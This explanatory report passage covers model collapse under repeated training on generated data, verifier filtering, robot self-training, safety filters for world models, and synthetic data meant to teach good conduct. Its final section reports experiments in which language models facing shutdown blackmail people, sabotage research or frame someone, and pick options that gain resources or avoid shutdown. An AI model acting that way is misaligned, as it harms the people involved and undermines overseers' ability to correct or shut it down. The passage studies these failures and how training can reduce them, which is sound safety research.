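The question has an exact answer for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each model generates new labels for the same inputs, and the next model trains on those labels. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's error. The values in the middle column are approximate.

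| Round | Replace the data each time | Use only the latest model's data, but more each round | Keep all data, real and generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

When each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the full noise of a new batch. When the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the middle column, each round adds about 1/i, and that sum grows without bound, though very slowly.

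Faster growth in the amount of data can also prevent collapse. Ott (2025) proves in a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, that for bell curves and linear regression, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or remain in the training set. In the cup example, doubling the number of samples every round would limit the total loss of expected variance to about 2%.

A little fresh real data also helps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which derives collapse under pure replacement, concludes that keeping even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively. In the cup example, if one of the 100 samples in each round is a new real measurement, the expected variance stops falling at about 66% of its original value. With ten, it stops at about 95%.

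Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with generated ones each round raised the error on held-out stories, while adding generated stories to the existing ones kept it level or lowered it. When the training set grew but contained only generated stories, the models still got worse, but more slowly than with replacement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment shows that later models can stay close to an earlier dataset even when that dataset was generated.

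The results for pictures of faces were less reassuring. With replacement, the generator eventually produced a single kind of face. With accumulation, it kept major differences such as gender but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses, and its error still rose slowly. A model can therefore lose rare features even if its average error stays below a limit.

### When generated data stay wrong

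Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a different assumption. In their analysis, generated data follow a different rule from real data, and the difference doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. For a linear model with plenty of data, the error is approximately

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, d is the number of quantities the model must learn, n is the total number of examples, p is the share of examples that are generated, and c² measures the mismatch between generated and real data. Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second, so if p stays above zero, the error eventually stops falling.

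Dohmatob and colleagues say that even 1% generated data can cause this kind of collapse. That is correct under their definition, but the harm may be very small. The error floor is 0.0001c² when 1% of the data is generated (p = 0.01), compared with 0.25c² when half is.

The same formula shows when imperfect data can help. Suppose σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 0.04. A developer with 2,000 real examples has an error of about 0.05, and adding 2,000 generated ones lowers it to 0.025 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.035. A developer with 200,000 real examples starts at 0.0005, and adding 200,000 generated ones raises the error to about 0.010. Robot developers are often in the first developer's position, so a lasting mismatch is a reason to reduce the share of generated data as real recordings accumulate, but not enough reason to reject it.

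The team's experiments support the general pattern. When they mixed generated stories into a GPT-2 model's training data, the model's error fell more slowly as the dataset grew. They expected the error to level off eventually, but their language experiment did not show this.

Which analysis fits a trajectory generator depends on the kind of error it makes. If the generator is slightly off because it learned from few recordings, more recordings will reduce the error, and the accumulation result fits better. If a video model persistently shows objects moving with a gripper that isn't holding them, generating a million more clips will repeat the error. This case is much closer to what Dohmatob and colleagues assume.

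### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse:

1. Error on real data rises catastrophically.
2. Error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. Error grows without limit over the rounds.
4. Variance shrinks toward zero.
5. Performance improves with more data at a different rate than before.
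6. Distinct kinds of data vanish or blur together.
7. Rare cases vanish.
8. The model produces things that the real data would never contain.

One result can therefore count as collapse in one paper and not in another. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called the increase collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau in the same graph as evidence against collapse.

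Definitions of collapse can also change within a paper. In Shumailov and colleagues' theorem about bell curves, the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. This happens because the curve's center wanders, not because its variance vanishes, since a curve that narrows to a spike at the right center stays within a fixed distance of the original. The error of their language models, however, settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They counted this result as collapse partly because later models wrote text that the first one would never have produced.

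Schaeffer and colleagues predict that training on web data will not cause error to explode, because nobody deletes the existing data each time a new model appears. They do expect rare cases to disappear, though they can't say how many or how fast. Two of them, including Schaeffer, also worked on the accumulation study, so their agreement with it isn't independent support.

Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, writing that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse and that collapse is generally irreversible. The first claim depends on assuming a lasting mismatch. The second holds for a model that learns only from its own output, but new recordings can restore a lost behavior. Their list of warning signs is more useful to a developer: output becomes less varied, the most common choices become even more common, and performance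 on rare cases declines early.

### Filtering pulls a model toward the verifier's belief

None of these results explains how repeated training could make a model better than the first one. Even in the accumulation result, the first model has the lowest error. Improvement requires new information, which a verifier in a generate-and-test loop can supply.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* analyzes this with linear regression. The true relationship is y = xᵀθ* + noise, where θ* is a list of unknown numbers. The verifier has its own belief about them, θ_c, and accepts a generated example if

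|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The verifier accepts an example only if it lies close enough to its prediction. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. After the first round, the model trains only on accepted examples.

In a single round, filtering removes some of the random error that the model inherited from its small real dataset, but it also pulls the model toward the verifier's bias. The model improves if the first effect is larger. The main theorem shows that over many rounds, the model's expected squared distance from the verifier's belief, θ_c, shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from noise that disappears as the number of accepted examples grows. The model therefore ends at the verifier's belief, whether or not that belief is true, and the verifier's strictness affects only how fast it gets there.

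In an invented example, a push slides a box 20 centimeters, but the verifier's estimate is 21. Each round of training removes a fifth of the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's, so the model's estimate approaches 21 over repeated rounds.

| Round | Error of a model that starts at 24 cm | Error of a model that starts at 19.6 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
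| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Limit | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The poor model keeps improving until its error matches the verifier's. The good model improves briefly as it approaches the true value, then moves past it and ends up worse than it started. A developer who stopped measuring after two rounds would conclude that filtering had helped both models.

The team tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The verifier was a network that estimated how real each image looked. The team kept the top 10% for each digit, which stopped the easiest digits from dominating the selection. They measured quality with FID, a score that is lower when generated images are closer to real ones.

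Without filtering, the images deteriorated severely. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the score (lower is better) improved quickly and then leveled off, reaching 21.17 at best. The team attributes the plateau partly to a loss of variety, since the verifier was more likely to reject the kinds of images that were hard for the generator. Weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.56, so using them to train a filter worked less well than using them as training data for the generator. Filtering makes more sense when the verifier's knowledge isn't available as examples, as when a person can recognize a good grasp but can't provide thousands of them.

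In a second test, a small language model summarized news articles, and the team kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, training on these summaries raised the model's score, which then leveled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting point, so repeated training on unfiltered output doesn't always cause visible damage within a few rounds.

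Sheen and Zhou find that when the verifier's belief is exactly right, repeated training can shrink the model's initial error by a constant factor each round, provided the verifier's tolerance is small compared with the random variation in the generated answers. Some variation is useful because a generator that always repeats the same wrong answer gives the filter nothing better to select, but too much makes the trained model worse. Their result covers training that updates the whole model. Like the theorem about biased verifiers, it applies to linear regression, and neither result guarantees the same behavior in a robot policy.

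### A robot policy that trains on its own successes

The argument that nobody deletes old data is weaker for robot policies than for web text, because robot developers do replace old data to save computing. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that practices in a simulator and learns from its successful attempts. One version of the method adds these attempts to all earlier data and retrains the policy from scratch. The other keeps only the new successes and fine-tunes the current policy, which takes less computing but risks forgetting.

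*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of what repeated training does by itself. Its policy also practiced in a simulator, which executed every trajectory, and a fixed rule determined whether each one succeeded. Because no world model generated the results, any decline must come from how the policy trained on its experience.

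The 7-billion-parameter policy had trained on one demonstration per task. In one set of experiments, it learned by copying its own successes. Each round had three blocks of practice and training. In each block, the policy attempted each of 64 starting arrangements eight times, and the team kept at most two successes per arrangement. Some runs accepted every updated policy. Others had a gate that accepted an update only if it did at least as well as its predecessor on 200 new arrangements.

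After six rounds on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, average success fell from 59.3% to 45.5% without the gate and from 60.2% to 58.0% with it, over three runs each. In an additional run without the gate, success ended at 1.2%. The policy got worse even though every trajectory it copied had succeeded, so checking trajectories one at a time is not enough to protect a policy from repeated training.

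The robot's sampling temperature during practice may explain part of the decline. It was set to 1.6 to vary the robot's actions, which makes unlikely actions more common. A policy that prefers one action to another by 90% to 10% would choose them about 80% and 20% of the time. If training copies those proportions, the next round of practice gives about 70% and 30%, and the one after that 63% and 37%. Keeping only successes counteracts this when the less preferred action is bad enough to cause failure, but not when it is just clumsy. Behavior would then become more random with each round, the opposite of what happens to the bell curve. The team did not test this explanation separately.

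The gate makes mistakes. When the training method stayed the same, the measured difference between an update and its predecessor had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so an update that is really two points worse passes more than a quarter of the time. The gate also can't improve a bad training method. Letting a language model revise the method between rounds raised final success on new arrangements by about 4 points, although those runs also tried twice as many updates. In several of those runs, the language model replaced copying with reinforcement learning, which also uses failed attempts.

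Another experiment began with reinforcement learning and tested whether the policy should generate its own data. In some runs, the latest policy generated the attempts. In the others, the original policy generated all of them, and a separate copy learned from them. After twelve rounds, the runs with an updated generator finished 7.3 to 8.7 points higher than those with a frozen one, depending on the tasks and the test. On new arrangements, the runs with an updated generator improved by 3.5 and 7.4 points on the two sets of tasks, while those with a frozen generator lost 3.8 and 1.3. Freezing the generator would prevent errors from passing into later batches, but here it did more harm than good, probably because the old policy's attempts became less relevant to what the new one needed to learn.

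One run from a later stage of the study shows how validation can miss a decline. The share of practice attempts that succeeded fell from 58% to 32% in one round, to 10% in the next, and eventually to 3%, while the retained policy's validation score stayed at about 65%. The policy always took its most likely action in validation but sampled from all its actions during practice. Its first choices could therefore remain good while the rest of its behavior, which supplied the training data, deteriorated. Wang and colleagues disclosed that, after seeing the results, they excluded this run from a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison favors their method and is based on the two remaining runs.

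### From copying to inventing

Most theories of collapse are about how well a model preserves the original data, but a generator of new behavior is supposed to depart from that data. Under the eighth definition, a trajectory that the real data would never contain is a sign of collapse, whether it shows a successful pour or a cup passing through a table. Measures of variety and closeness to the data can't distinguish between these cases, so they are poor guides to whether a new trajectory is correct.

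Real data also protect only the behavior they contain. DreamGen's robot recordings, for example, included no pouring. If its developers repeatedly retrained their video generator on those recordings and its own generated pours, the recordings would help preserve picking and placing. Under the accumulation result, keeping every generated pour in the training data would limit how far later models drift from the first generator's pours, even if those pours were wrong.

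Repeated training on generated data may do less harm to behavior built from familiar parts. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. If that extended to robots, a generator might lose the quirks of individual demonstrations but keep reusable skills such as reaching and gripping. The prediction comes from simplified, linear networks, and the paper says the theory still needs to be extended to nonlinear ones.

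Practice in a simulator can supply new information as well as new behavior. Grislain and colleagues start some of their robot's attempts from the end of earlier successful attempts, so objects are in positions that the standard starting arrangements never produce. The simulator determines what happens next, so the successful attempts extend the data beyond the original demonstrations.

Selection can also preserve a rare new technique that plain copying would probably lose. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a new technique that always passes the verifier, while other attempts pass 1% of the time. The new technique then makes up 9% of the accepted data. If the next generator reproduces that share, the technique makes up 91% of the accepted data after another round, and it would spread just as fast if it passed only by exploiting a flaw in the verifier.

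## Who can confirm that a generated physical action is safe?

Repeated training spreads whatever a verifier accepts, so one wrong idea of safety can affect a large share of the data. Safety is also harder to verify than success, because the most direct test of a dangerous action is to carry it out. Developers can avoid the danger by having a world model predict the outcome and a classifier judge the prediction:

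label = C(f(s, a))

Here f predicts the result of taking action a in situation s, and C labels that result safe or unsafe. This arrangement is circular because when f wrongly predicts a harmless result, C labels the action safe, even if C never mislabels the results it receives.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that has to avoid a circular area and a rectangular one. The training data never show the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives into it, the car in that prediction suddenly jumps to a safe place. A classifier applied to the last predicted frame would correctly label the car in that frame as safe.

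The mistake also affects earlier decisions. The team's method assigns each situation a safety value that, slightly simplified, is:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

Here z is the world model's compressed description of the situation, ℓ(z) is a safety margin that is negative in a failure, and z′ is the predicted next situation. The maximum is over all the actions the robot could take, so a situation can be no safer than the best future the robot can still reach. Suppose a car has a margin of 2 now but is about to hit a wall whatever it does, which would bring the margin to −1. Its value should be −1. But if the model wrongly predicts that even one action leads to a situation with a value of 2, the computed value is 2 and the danger is hidden.

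### Treating uncertainty as danger

Seo and colleagues' remedy is a safety filter, a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. They build it in five steps:

1. They train five or ten small networks on the same recordings to predict the next situation. Each network gives a range of possible results.
2. They measure how much the networks disagree. The measure, u, subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions from the spread of all of them combined. This separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness.
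3. They set a threshold, ε, for how much disagreement is normal.
4. They replace the margin ℓ(z) with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold.
5. They use this margin to train a safety value and a backup policy inside the world model. When a proposed action leads to a low value, the backup policy takes over.

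The networks evaluate the situation and action together because the predicted result can look ordinary, as it does when the car jumps to safety. In one test, a detector that checked only the situation led to 78% accuracy in telling safe states from unsafe ones, compared with 93% for a similar detector that also checked the action.

The team chose the threshold with conformal prediction, a way of setting a cutoff from held-out examples so that similar new examples rarely exceed it. For a real robot playing Jenga, they held out 30 trajectories. For each one, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of its steps stayed below. They set the threshold to the 28th smallest of these 30 levels, since 0.9 × 31 rounds up to 28. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps fall below this threshold.

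That guarantee limits false alarms on familiar behavior, but it doesn't establish how many unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch, because the calculation uses no examples of them. As with the corridor robot's door, networks that share a wrong assumption will make similar predictions, and the filter can let an unsafe action through. Seo and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee zero failures, and that the world model can be wrong even about situations the filter classifies as familiar.

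### How well the filter worked

The filter distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with 94% accuracy when the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives in which the car never entered the dangerous area. But in this test, the unfamiliar states were nearly the same as the dangerous ones. In another car test, the region outside the map was unfamiliar but harmless, and the team used the car's true position to turn off the uncertainty penalty there. A robot working from camera images may not have access to its true position.

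In that second test, the recordings included 50 random drives, some of which hit the obstacle. A filter that recognized only known failures classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and also accounting for uncertainty cut this to 5%. With 500 random drives, both filters were 97% accurate, so accounting for uncertainty no longer gave an advantage once the recordings included more examples of danger.

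In a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and lack of knowledge | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and all uncertainty, including randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

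Separating a lack of knowledge from randomness greatly reduced the number of unfinished attempts but slightly increased the number of failures. Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's. That policy failed in 63% of attempts by itself and 26% with the filter, though the filter left another 33% unfinished.

In the Jenga test, the team replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the filter that recognized only known failures, and in 8% with the filter that also used uncertainty. This is good evidence that the second filter can stop bad moves on a real robot. But the test used only sequences that had originally failed, so it doesn't measure how often the filter interrupts good moves, and the world model's training data already included 90 failures.

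### Correcting the filter with real observations

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a case in which the networks agree but are wrong. A simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed, and it was no higher inside the zone than outside.

Another method, ACoFi, also failed to prevent the crash. It adjusts its caution by comparing a safety estimate with that estimate's training target, but both came from the same wrong world model, so their agreement showed only that the model was consistent with itself.

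Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot's sensors report a moment later. They use recent errors to set a radius, q, around the next prediction, and then use the lowest safety value within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), for all z within a distance q of ẑ

Here ẑ is the predicted next situation. If the predictions have been accurate, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction errors rose, q grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. The team also capped q so that the filter wouldn't consider situations too far from the prediction.

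They then tested four filters on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. In 480 runs, they replayed successful and failed throws under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, and with camera images delayed by two thirds of a second. Seo and colleagues' new filter prevented the most failures with delayed images, twice as many as the next best filter. It also continued to prevent many failures with the jerk.

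In a simulated task where an arm had to avoid knocking over a vase, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures after the team disturbed the world model's timing or observations. But it often classified the situation as unfamiliar, and the robot stalled. With the new filter, the robot completed more tasks but had somewhat more failures.

A filter that reacts to errors needs time to notice them. A slippery floor gives some warning before a crash, but a robot stepping onto a staircase may get none. A more basic limit for training data is that an imagined trajectory has no sensor readings to compare with its predictions, so the filter can protect a working robot but can't label trajectories the robot has never carried out.

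### Safe actions that a filter must refuse

A cautious filter can also refuse so many actions that it becomes useless. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trace part of this problem to the compressed description the filter receives. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have nearly the same description, a filter that refuses the dangerous action will usually refuse the safe one too.

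They group similar descriptions and actions into cells, then measure the overlap, which is the share of safe examples that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous example. If 40 of 100 safe examples share a cell with a dangerous one, the overlap is 40%. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 40 safe examples in order to refuse every dangerous one.

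The test used a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block, which was visible in the camera images but not included in the ball's position and speed readings. It compared three filters, each calibrated to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The last column shows how often a planner reached its goal with each filter when the block did not cut off the route.

| What the filter receives | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
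|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's description | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The description from a world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A description from a separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The trained filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because they could make different decisions within the same cell. The overlap also depends on cell size. When the descriptions were split into twice as many divisions, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the world model and 37% for the separate network.

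The team also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter using the world model's description made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The block was in the images, but the world model's learned description left it out, so no classifier using only that description could tell which scene made the action dangerous.

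The conformal guarantee in this study is more useful than the one for Seo and colleagues' filter. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold using known dangerous actions, so the guarantee limits how many dangers the filter misses. But the limit is an average over dangers like those in the calibration data, so a filter can meet the 2% target overall and still accept 15% of the dangers caused by the block, as the first filter did.

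With the separate network as its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. Contacts with the block fell from 11% to 1% of episodes, and contacts with walls fell from 37% to 6%. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they are a good reason to keep the safety check separate from the model that makes the predictions.

### People judging imagined behavior

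Mootz and colleagues could take their safety labels from a simulator that computed every collision. Developers without such a simulator can ask people for labels. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, an early DeepMind method in which a world model generates behavior, a person scores each step, and the scores are used to train a reward model. An agent acts in the environment only after the person is satisfied with the reward model.

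ReQueST shows the person behavior on which several reward models disagree, behavior with a high predicted reward, behavior with a low predicted reward, and behavior unlike anything it has already shown. The highest-scoring behavior lets the person catch actions that the reward model scores too highly, and the lowest-scoring behavior provides examples of danger.

In a simple navigation test, the agent started in one corner during training and near a trap in the opposite corner during testing. Methods that learned only from the agent's own training runs rarely encountered the trap. ReQueST generated situations in and around the trap, and after enough labels the agent's crash rate fell to 0%. In these tests, a program that gave correct scores took the place of a person.

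*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a later test with real people in a three-dimensional simulated world. The study trained the world model on 160 hours of careful exploration by people and the reward model on 10 hours of human scoring. The agent learned to collect objects with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Most of the remaining events were mistakes by the people exploring.

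A person's judgment is independent of the world model, but the model generates the video that the person judges. Someone who watches the imagined car jump out of the rectangle might notice that the movement is impossible. If the video instead shows the car driving smoothly through the rectangle, the person can't tell that the area is dangerous. People may also be unable to judge behavior whose effects take a long time to appear. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the full paper on ReQueST, gives drug treatments and public transit as examples.

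### A simulator's penalty score

A simulator can score each example, so people don't have to. For ReSim, the driving model trained partly on staged bad driving, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 35,000 clips from the CARLA simulator. CARLA gives each clip an infraction score that penalizes collisions, traffic light violations, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly. The reward model learns to predict this score from video. To judge a proposed path on a real street, ReSim generates a four-second video of the car following it, and the reward model scores the video.

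The team tested this on 300 difficult scenes where one of two driving policies succeeded and the other failed. On their own, the policies scored 47.7 and 47.2 out of 100. Choosing between them with ReSim and its reward model raised the score to 74.1, a little over half of the possible gain, since always choosing the better one would have given 94.2. Averaging the two policies' paths gave 66.8, so much of that gain didn't require predicting the future.

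CARLA's rules are independent of ReSim, but the reward model is less independent. It learned from clips that also helped train ReSim, so both can have the same gaps. On real streets, it also judges ReSim's predicted video rather than the actual outcome. If ReSim shows a car passing through a barrier unharmed, the reward model may not penalize the action.

The reward model may also miss dangers that the infraction score doesn't count, such as frightening a cyclist into swerving. Wang and colleagues add that the value of this kind of evaluation depends partly on whether the simulated conditions cover those the system will face.

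### Reproducing predicted accidents with props

A real trial can show whether a predicted accident would happen. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to search for unsafe behavior before testing on a robot. They fine-tuned Veo on robot data and added hazards to photographs of a robot's table. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept only hazardous, ambiguous scenarios in which the robot needed both the image and the instruction to act safely. The robot's policy then acted inside the video model.

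In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot was predicted to touch a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it was predicted to close a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same unsafe things. This is the strongest confirmation among these methods because the robot's real behavior and real physics determined the result.

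However, it confirms only the accidents that the team chose to reproduce. The study doesn't report how many scenarios Veo predicted to be safe, or how often the real robot would have acted unsafely in them. A developer can estimate that rate by also replaying a random sample of these scenarios on the robot. Even if all 30 scenarios in a sample turn out safe, as many as 10% of those predicted to be safe could plausibly be dangerous.

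Across more than 1,600 real trials in the study's ordinary tests, Veo's predictions ranked policies well by how often they succeeded, but underestimated the success rates themselves. Ranking policies on everyday tasks is easier than predicting a rare injury, and Veo sometimes made objects appear from nowhere when the gripper touched something. Each test also lasted only eight seconds, too short to show what happens if a robot leaves a plastic bowl on a warm stove. Testing with props doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an artificial hand can't reproduce how a person would pull away.

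### Dangers that the generator never proposes

All these labels depend on something first producing the dangerous situation. A person can't score a trap that the world model never generates, and a team can't rebuild an accident that nobody predicted. Searching for new behavior helps only if the system's measure of novelty leads to new dangers. When ReQueST searched for the most novel behavior in a car racing game, it produced a car standing still.

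Testers can add situations themselves, but their intuition about what matters can be wrong. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that picked up and placed objects successfully about 65% of the time. Having a person stand near the table made little difference, but changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut success to about 10%. Their method edits photographs to show such changes and measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. Over twelve kinds of change, its predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another.

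The method correctly predicted that the table's height would matter more than the person. But Majumdar and colleagues had to put the table's height on the list of changes before the method could test it.

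## Do written examples of good conduct teach language models to behave well?

Developers of language models also want examples of safe behavior in situations that have seldom arisen. There are few real records of an AI system behaving well when it controls something important, learns that its operators plan to shut it down, or finds an easy way to cheat. The internet has plenty of stories about AI systems that behave badly. Developers therefore have language models write the missing examples, as advice, stories, transcripts and documents about how a good AI acts.

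A written example of good conduct has no physics to get wrong. In the earlier example of an office assistant that asks before deleting payroll records, it doesn't matter that the folder never existed. But the developer has to believe that asking was right, and that a model trained on the transcript will also behave well in situations the transcript doesn't describe.

A transcript in which an assistant asks before deleting payroll files can't guarantee that a model will learn the intended rule, because the example fits several. The assistant might be following a rule about payroll files, about deleting any file, or about any action that can't be undone. A model that learns a rule about deletion could still overwrite the payroll records without asking.

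### Advice and rehearsal

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of such data, using several kinds on Anthropic's Claude models. The main test puts a model in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The team measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average was 22%.

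The team first had Claude write dilemmas much like those in the test and respond to them. A language model then selected about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

The team then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instructions before training. The new responses included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, while many of the old ones had ignored the temptation. Training on the new responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

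In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to cut off without human approval. Claude says it shouldn't be the one to pick a number, and suggests faster approval procedures and separate limits for reversible and irreversible measures.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Approximate size in tokens (word pieces) | Misconduct in the dilemma test |
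|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test's, right choices only | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The last row leaves out the usual step in which Claude reread the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and then rewrote each piece of advice. Without that rewrite, the advice was almost useless for this purpose.

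Anthropic also runs an automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best on its overall measure, while rehearsing dilemmas brought little improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, fits this pattern. It had rehearsed the dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike those dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not rehearsed them. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

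Kutasov and colleagues think a model learns more from the reasons for right choices than from the choices themselves. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, but reasons can't be the whole explanation, because the larger set of dilemmas also included them and still produced worse audit results than the advice. The dilemmas' shared structure probably matters too. A model trained on tens of thousands of them can learn to recognize that structure and behave well when it appears, which it can't do with advice on subjects as different as power grids and copyright disputes.

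Another of the team's experiments supports the value of variety. The team added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations used to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Behavior in the dilemma test improved faster, even though the tools were no use for the requests.

### Stories, documents and the Claude character

The same team also trained models on text without user conversations. Some of it discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts or podcast transcripts. The rest was fiction that showed AI characters behaving well and narrated their thoughts and reasons. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that otherwise had only generic chat training. The stories weren't written to resemble the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

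Documents taught the constitution's contents better than questions and answers containing the same information. The team suspects that a model trained to answer questions about unfamiliar facts also learns that the assistant makes things up. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, so ordinary further training doesn't necessarily erase them.

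Some of the good behavior seems to depend on the model acting as a character called Claude. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A model could therefore learn how Claude behaves and still act differently when a situation leads it to take on another role.

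Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, are less optimistic overall. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods and data for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods developed by 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. These failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure every attempt. The results show that a fix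 for a known failure can carry over to new tests of it, which is easier than improving behavior in situations nobody has thought to measure.

### Teaching conduct during pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model whose safety training doesn't cover a situation falls back on what it learned from internet text about how AI systems act. If so, developers could change that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models almost from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied only the material about AI:

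1. One model trained on ordinary web text.
2. Another trained on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
3. A third had ordinary text plus documents about AI systems that misbehave, which made up about 1% of the total.
4. The last had ordinary text plus the same share of documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, language models had written thousands of documents about similar scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents.

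| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

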